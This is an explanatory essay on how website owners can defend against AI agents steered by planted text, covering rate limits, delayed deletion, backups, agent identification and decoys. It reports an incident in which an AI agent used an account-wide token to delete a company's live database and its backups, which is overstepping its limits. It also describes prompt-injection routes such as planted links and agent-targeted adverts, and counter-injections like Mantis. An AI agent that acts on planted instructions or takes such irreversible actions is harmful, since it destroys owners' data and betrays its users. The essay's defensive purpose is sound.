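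All these limits block some legitimate research. The owner can offer researchers a downloadable copy of the data, or run public queries on a copy of the database on another machine. If a query overloads that machine, the main site keeps working.

### Rate limits and many addresses

A rate limit restricts how many requests a visitor can send in a given time. Sites usually identify visitors by IP address, which works well against one program sending thousands of requests from one machine.

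Limiting searches per address works less well against many agents. Suppose a site has 50 connections and allows each address 10 searches a minute. An agent that waits 30 seconds for each answer before searching again makes only 2 searches a minute, so it never reaches the limit. But if 100 such agents arrive every hour and each sends 100 searches, they need 83 connections. An hourly limit of 20 searches per address would reduce this to about 17 if each agent has its own address. No limit per address will help if 10,000 agents send one search each.

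When agents share an address, a strict limit or a block on it also affects users whose agents have never read the planted text.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites earlier findings that bots have evaded basic detection by changing addresses and keeping their traffic low. Agents that follow instructions in a blog comment may look much the same in the library's log, even though nobody has tried to disguise them.

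The library can also limit the search page as a whole. PostgreSQL can restrict the number of connections for each login, so the owner could give the search page 20 of the 50 connections. During a flood of searches, many will fail, including those of the library's own readers, but people can still renew their loans.

### Links that change data

When someone clicks a link, their browser normally sends a GET request. Under the HTTP standard, a GET request should only retrieve data. Changing data should require another type of request, such as the POST request that a form sends. Some sites break this rule with links that delete an entry or confirm a reservation as soon as anyone opens them.

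People usually read a link before they click it. A program that opens every link on a page may delete every entry its login allows it to delete. Search crawlers already posed this risk, since those in Zalewski's 2001 experiment followed links without judging what they would do. An AI agent adds to the risk because it may be logged in as its user. Planted text then only has to persuade the agent to open an address, a routine step that many harnesses allow without user confirmation.

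Using a form instead of a link to change data prevents accidental changes, but an agent can also submit a form. Many sites put a secret value in each form so that another website can't make a visitor's browser submit it. This doesn't stop an agent that opens the page itself, because the agent receives the secret value with the form.

### Confirmation and delayed deletion

An agent can click "Yes" on a confirmation page, so a site can instead ask for something the agent is less likely to have, such as a code from the user's phone. The site can also delay a deletion and let the user cancel it.

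Railway, which hosted the database that an agent deleted at PocketOS, already had such a delay, but only for deletions made on its website's dashboard. It kept a volume (the storage that holds a database) deleted there for 48 hours, but its API, the interface for other programs, deleted volumes at once. Before Railway changed this, an employee told a customer in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that a volume deleted through the API on 13 April 2026 was gone for good. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

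The agent had found an access token for the customer's entire account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that the company hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. A single-project token might have kept the agent away from the live database. The delay would have limited the harm with either kind of token.

The delay causes some problems. One customer reported in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that a deleted volume still counted towards their storage allowance, so they couldn't start a replacement. Another, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, thought the deletion had failed because the volume was still listed.

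Someone also has to notice the deletion in time. In the forum thread *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, Railway's support bot told the user egartei5 that Railway emails the workspace's administrator a link to cancel the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening and nobody reads that email over the weekend, the deletion becomes final at six on Sunday.

### Backups

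Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that the agent had deleted the database and its backups in one call, and that Railway kept those backups on the same volume (ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*). Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Either way, one request cut the customer off from both the data and the backups. Railway recovered the database. It also keeps disaster backups at another location, though Abdelwahab doesn't say whether it needed them for the recovery.

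A backup protects the site only if the login that runs the site can't delete the backup. Staff also need to test it by restoring it on a spare machine, because a backup program can fail for months or leave out a table without anyone noticing.

How far back the backups go matters most when records are altered. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent changes the shelf numbers of 400 books and the library's staff notice ten days later, every remaining daily backup contains the wrong numbers. A weekly backup from before the change should still exist, but a library that had chosen only daily backups would have no clean copy.

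### Keeping planted text off the site

A site can also host planted text used to attack someone else. Only the site's owner and the text's author can easily remove it.

Visitors can plant prompt injections in comments, reviews and listings. Park notes that they can also use feedback forms, which a company's own AI assistant may read later, so site owners have their own reason to check them. In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found injections from outside contributors, such as companies advertising jobs, on 2,058 pages across only 25 hosts. A few large platforms could therefore remove much of this text, though planted comments were more scattered.

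A filter for known phrases takes little compute, and it would catch most of the planted text that researchers have found, since they found it by searching for such phrases. It would also flag articles about prompt injection. Filters that use a model can recognise new wording, but *WARD* (2026) reports that existing training data covers a narrow range of general-purpose websites, which makes detectors unreliable on email, messaging and social media. Khodayari and colleagues note that planted text may also manipulate a language model used as a filter.

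A filter is unlikely to catch a comment asking readers to check how many Austen books the town library has, because the request is ordinary and contains no sign that the library might receive ten thousand searches as a result.

Hidden text is easier for site owners to prevent. If a comment form accepts only plain text, visitors can't use formatting to hide a sentence from people while leaving it readable to an agent. The page's markup can also label each comment as a visitor's contribution, which may help models that receive the page's structure.

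Adverts are harder to check because a visitor's browser usually loads them from an advertising company's server, and the site's owner may never see them. That server can also show different adverts to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (2025) points out that AI agents look more alike to a server than people do, so an attacker could recognise them and show the planted text only to them. A person reviewing the advert would then see nothing wrong.

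### Recognising AI agents

The simplest defence is to list the search page in robots.txt, but this works only if agents follow the file. A site that recognises AI agents can also set separate limits for them or direct them to a downloadable copy of its data. To recognise them, it can check a visitor's IP address and the name its software gives. But any program can give a false name, and some agents run in the user's own browser on a home connection, so their address and software name look like the user's.

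*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a proposed way for agents to prove their identity. The agent operator has a secret key for signing requests and publishes a matching key at a web address. Each signed request includes that address, so the site can fetch the published key and check the signature.

If agents signed their requests, the library could apply one limit to all of an operator's agents, whatever addresses they use, and would have a better idea of whom to contact. But a valid signature doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. An honest operator's agent that followed instructions in a blog comment would sign the resulting search like any other.

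Signing is voluntary, and an operator can abandon one identity and create another. Someone who intercepts a basic signature can also reuse it for other requests to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare, which already checks these signatures for its customers, recommends about a minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog.

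Web Bot Auth isn't yet an internet standard. According to the blog, the working group planned to submit its specifications by 30 April 2026, but in September the protocol was still in the group's first draft.

A site can also use visitors' behaviour to detect AI agents. Wang and colleagues built a website on which visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Seven AI browsing agents each completed 1,000 runs, and 56 students did the same tasks three times each. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

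The classifier's test runs came from the same agents and tasks as its training data, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise a new agent on another site. Developers could also make their agents type and scroll more like people. An agent that sends searches from a script doesn't type or scroll, so this method would have little to measure.

### Text that addresses the agent

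Some owners use prompt injection themselves, to expose AI agents or drive them away. Researchers proposed several versions in 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* used it to detect AI agents among the attackers on a decoy server. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* introduced Mantis, which sets up fake services and plants instructions in their replies to mislead attacking agents. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* put a prompt injection in the greeting a server sends to new connections, but found that agents sometimes ignored it.

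Hidden instructions to AI tools are easy for a site owner to add, and mild ones can be reasonable. If a form asks AI tools to include a certain word, staff have a reason to look more closely at submissions that contain it. The word is only weak evidence of misuse, because someone using a screen reader may hear the hidden text and follow it in good faith, and a genuine applicant may have used an assistant only to correct their spelling.

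Text planted as a barrier relies on models obeying instructions they find in a page, the same weakness that attacks exploit. Models seldom obeyed planted text in Khodayari and colleagues' summarising trials, and developers are training them to obey it less. Such text also tends to stop the wrong visitors, because a small model that reads pages aloud to a blind person may obey it, while a well-defended agent will ignore it even when its user wants to copy the whole site. Khodayari and colleagues describe current planted text as a source of friction rather than a reliable way to control agents.

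Commands to delete files or databases are much harder to justify. The agent may belong to someone who has done nothing wrong, and even an agent that is attacking the site may be following text that a stranger planted elsewhere. Mantis has an active mode that leads an agent to compromise the attacker's own computer. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) says that such methods aren't generally applicable because they can count as hacking back.

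The researchers' own system identifies attacking agents without prompt injection. It offers fake credentials on a decoy service, but to get them an agent must first write something, such as a record of the change it wants to make. The system uses differences in models' wording and the details they include to tell them apart, and the decoy may also ask for the model's name. On two such decoys, the system picked the right model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of cases. The writing still helped identify the model when the researchers told agents to give a false name.

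The decoy identifies only agents that look for credentials, and an agent that floods the catalogue with searches might never find it. Some agents also recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which one hacking agent correctly identified 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions described the signs to look for, compared with 19% when they did not.

A site owner can also write to agents openly, without trying to override their task. Epoch AI's hotline worked this way, and the agents used it. A library could put a notice on its search page with a link to download the full catalogue. An agent that needs the data has a reason to follow the link, and people can use it too.

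### Old defences and new visitors

Wang et al. and Pasquini et al. measured how well a site can recognise AI agents, and Pedro et al. measured what a read-only login prevents. The evidence for parameterised queries, time limits, rate limits and backups comes mainly from their long use against human attackers, scanners and crawlers.

That experience should apply fully to parameterised queries and permissions, because the database treats an agent's request like any other. It is a less reliable guide to measures that depend on how visitors behave. A rate limit per address works best when an attacker has few addresses, and a confirmation page works only if whoever clicks has understood the question. Delayed deletion depends on a person checking their email rather than on the agent's behaviour.

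### Who should pay

Site owners can reasonably ask why they should pay for defences against other people's agents. Khodayari and colleagues also place the ultimate responsibility on agent developers, who choose the model, its tools, and the format in which it receives pages. Site owners, such as a volunteer who runs a local history site, don't control these choices.

Sites already needed most of these defences, because a SQL injection flaw or the lack of a separate backup put them at risk from human attackers and automated scanners. If an agent's operator does nothing to control it, only the site can refuse its requests.

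This reply is less convincing for costs that agents do add, such as larger servers, bot detection, and staff time spent removing unwanted accounts. Agent operators could often prevent these costs more cheaply than sites can, because one limit in an agent's software protects every site it visits, while each site has to set up its own.

Owners could recover some of the money by charging for access, and Cloudflare offers a system for this called pay per crawl. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that a site has to detect an AI bot before it can bill for the visit. Operators that disguise their agents might therefore avoid paying.
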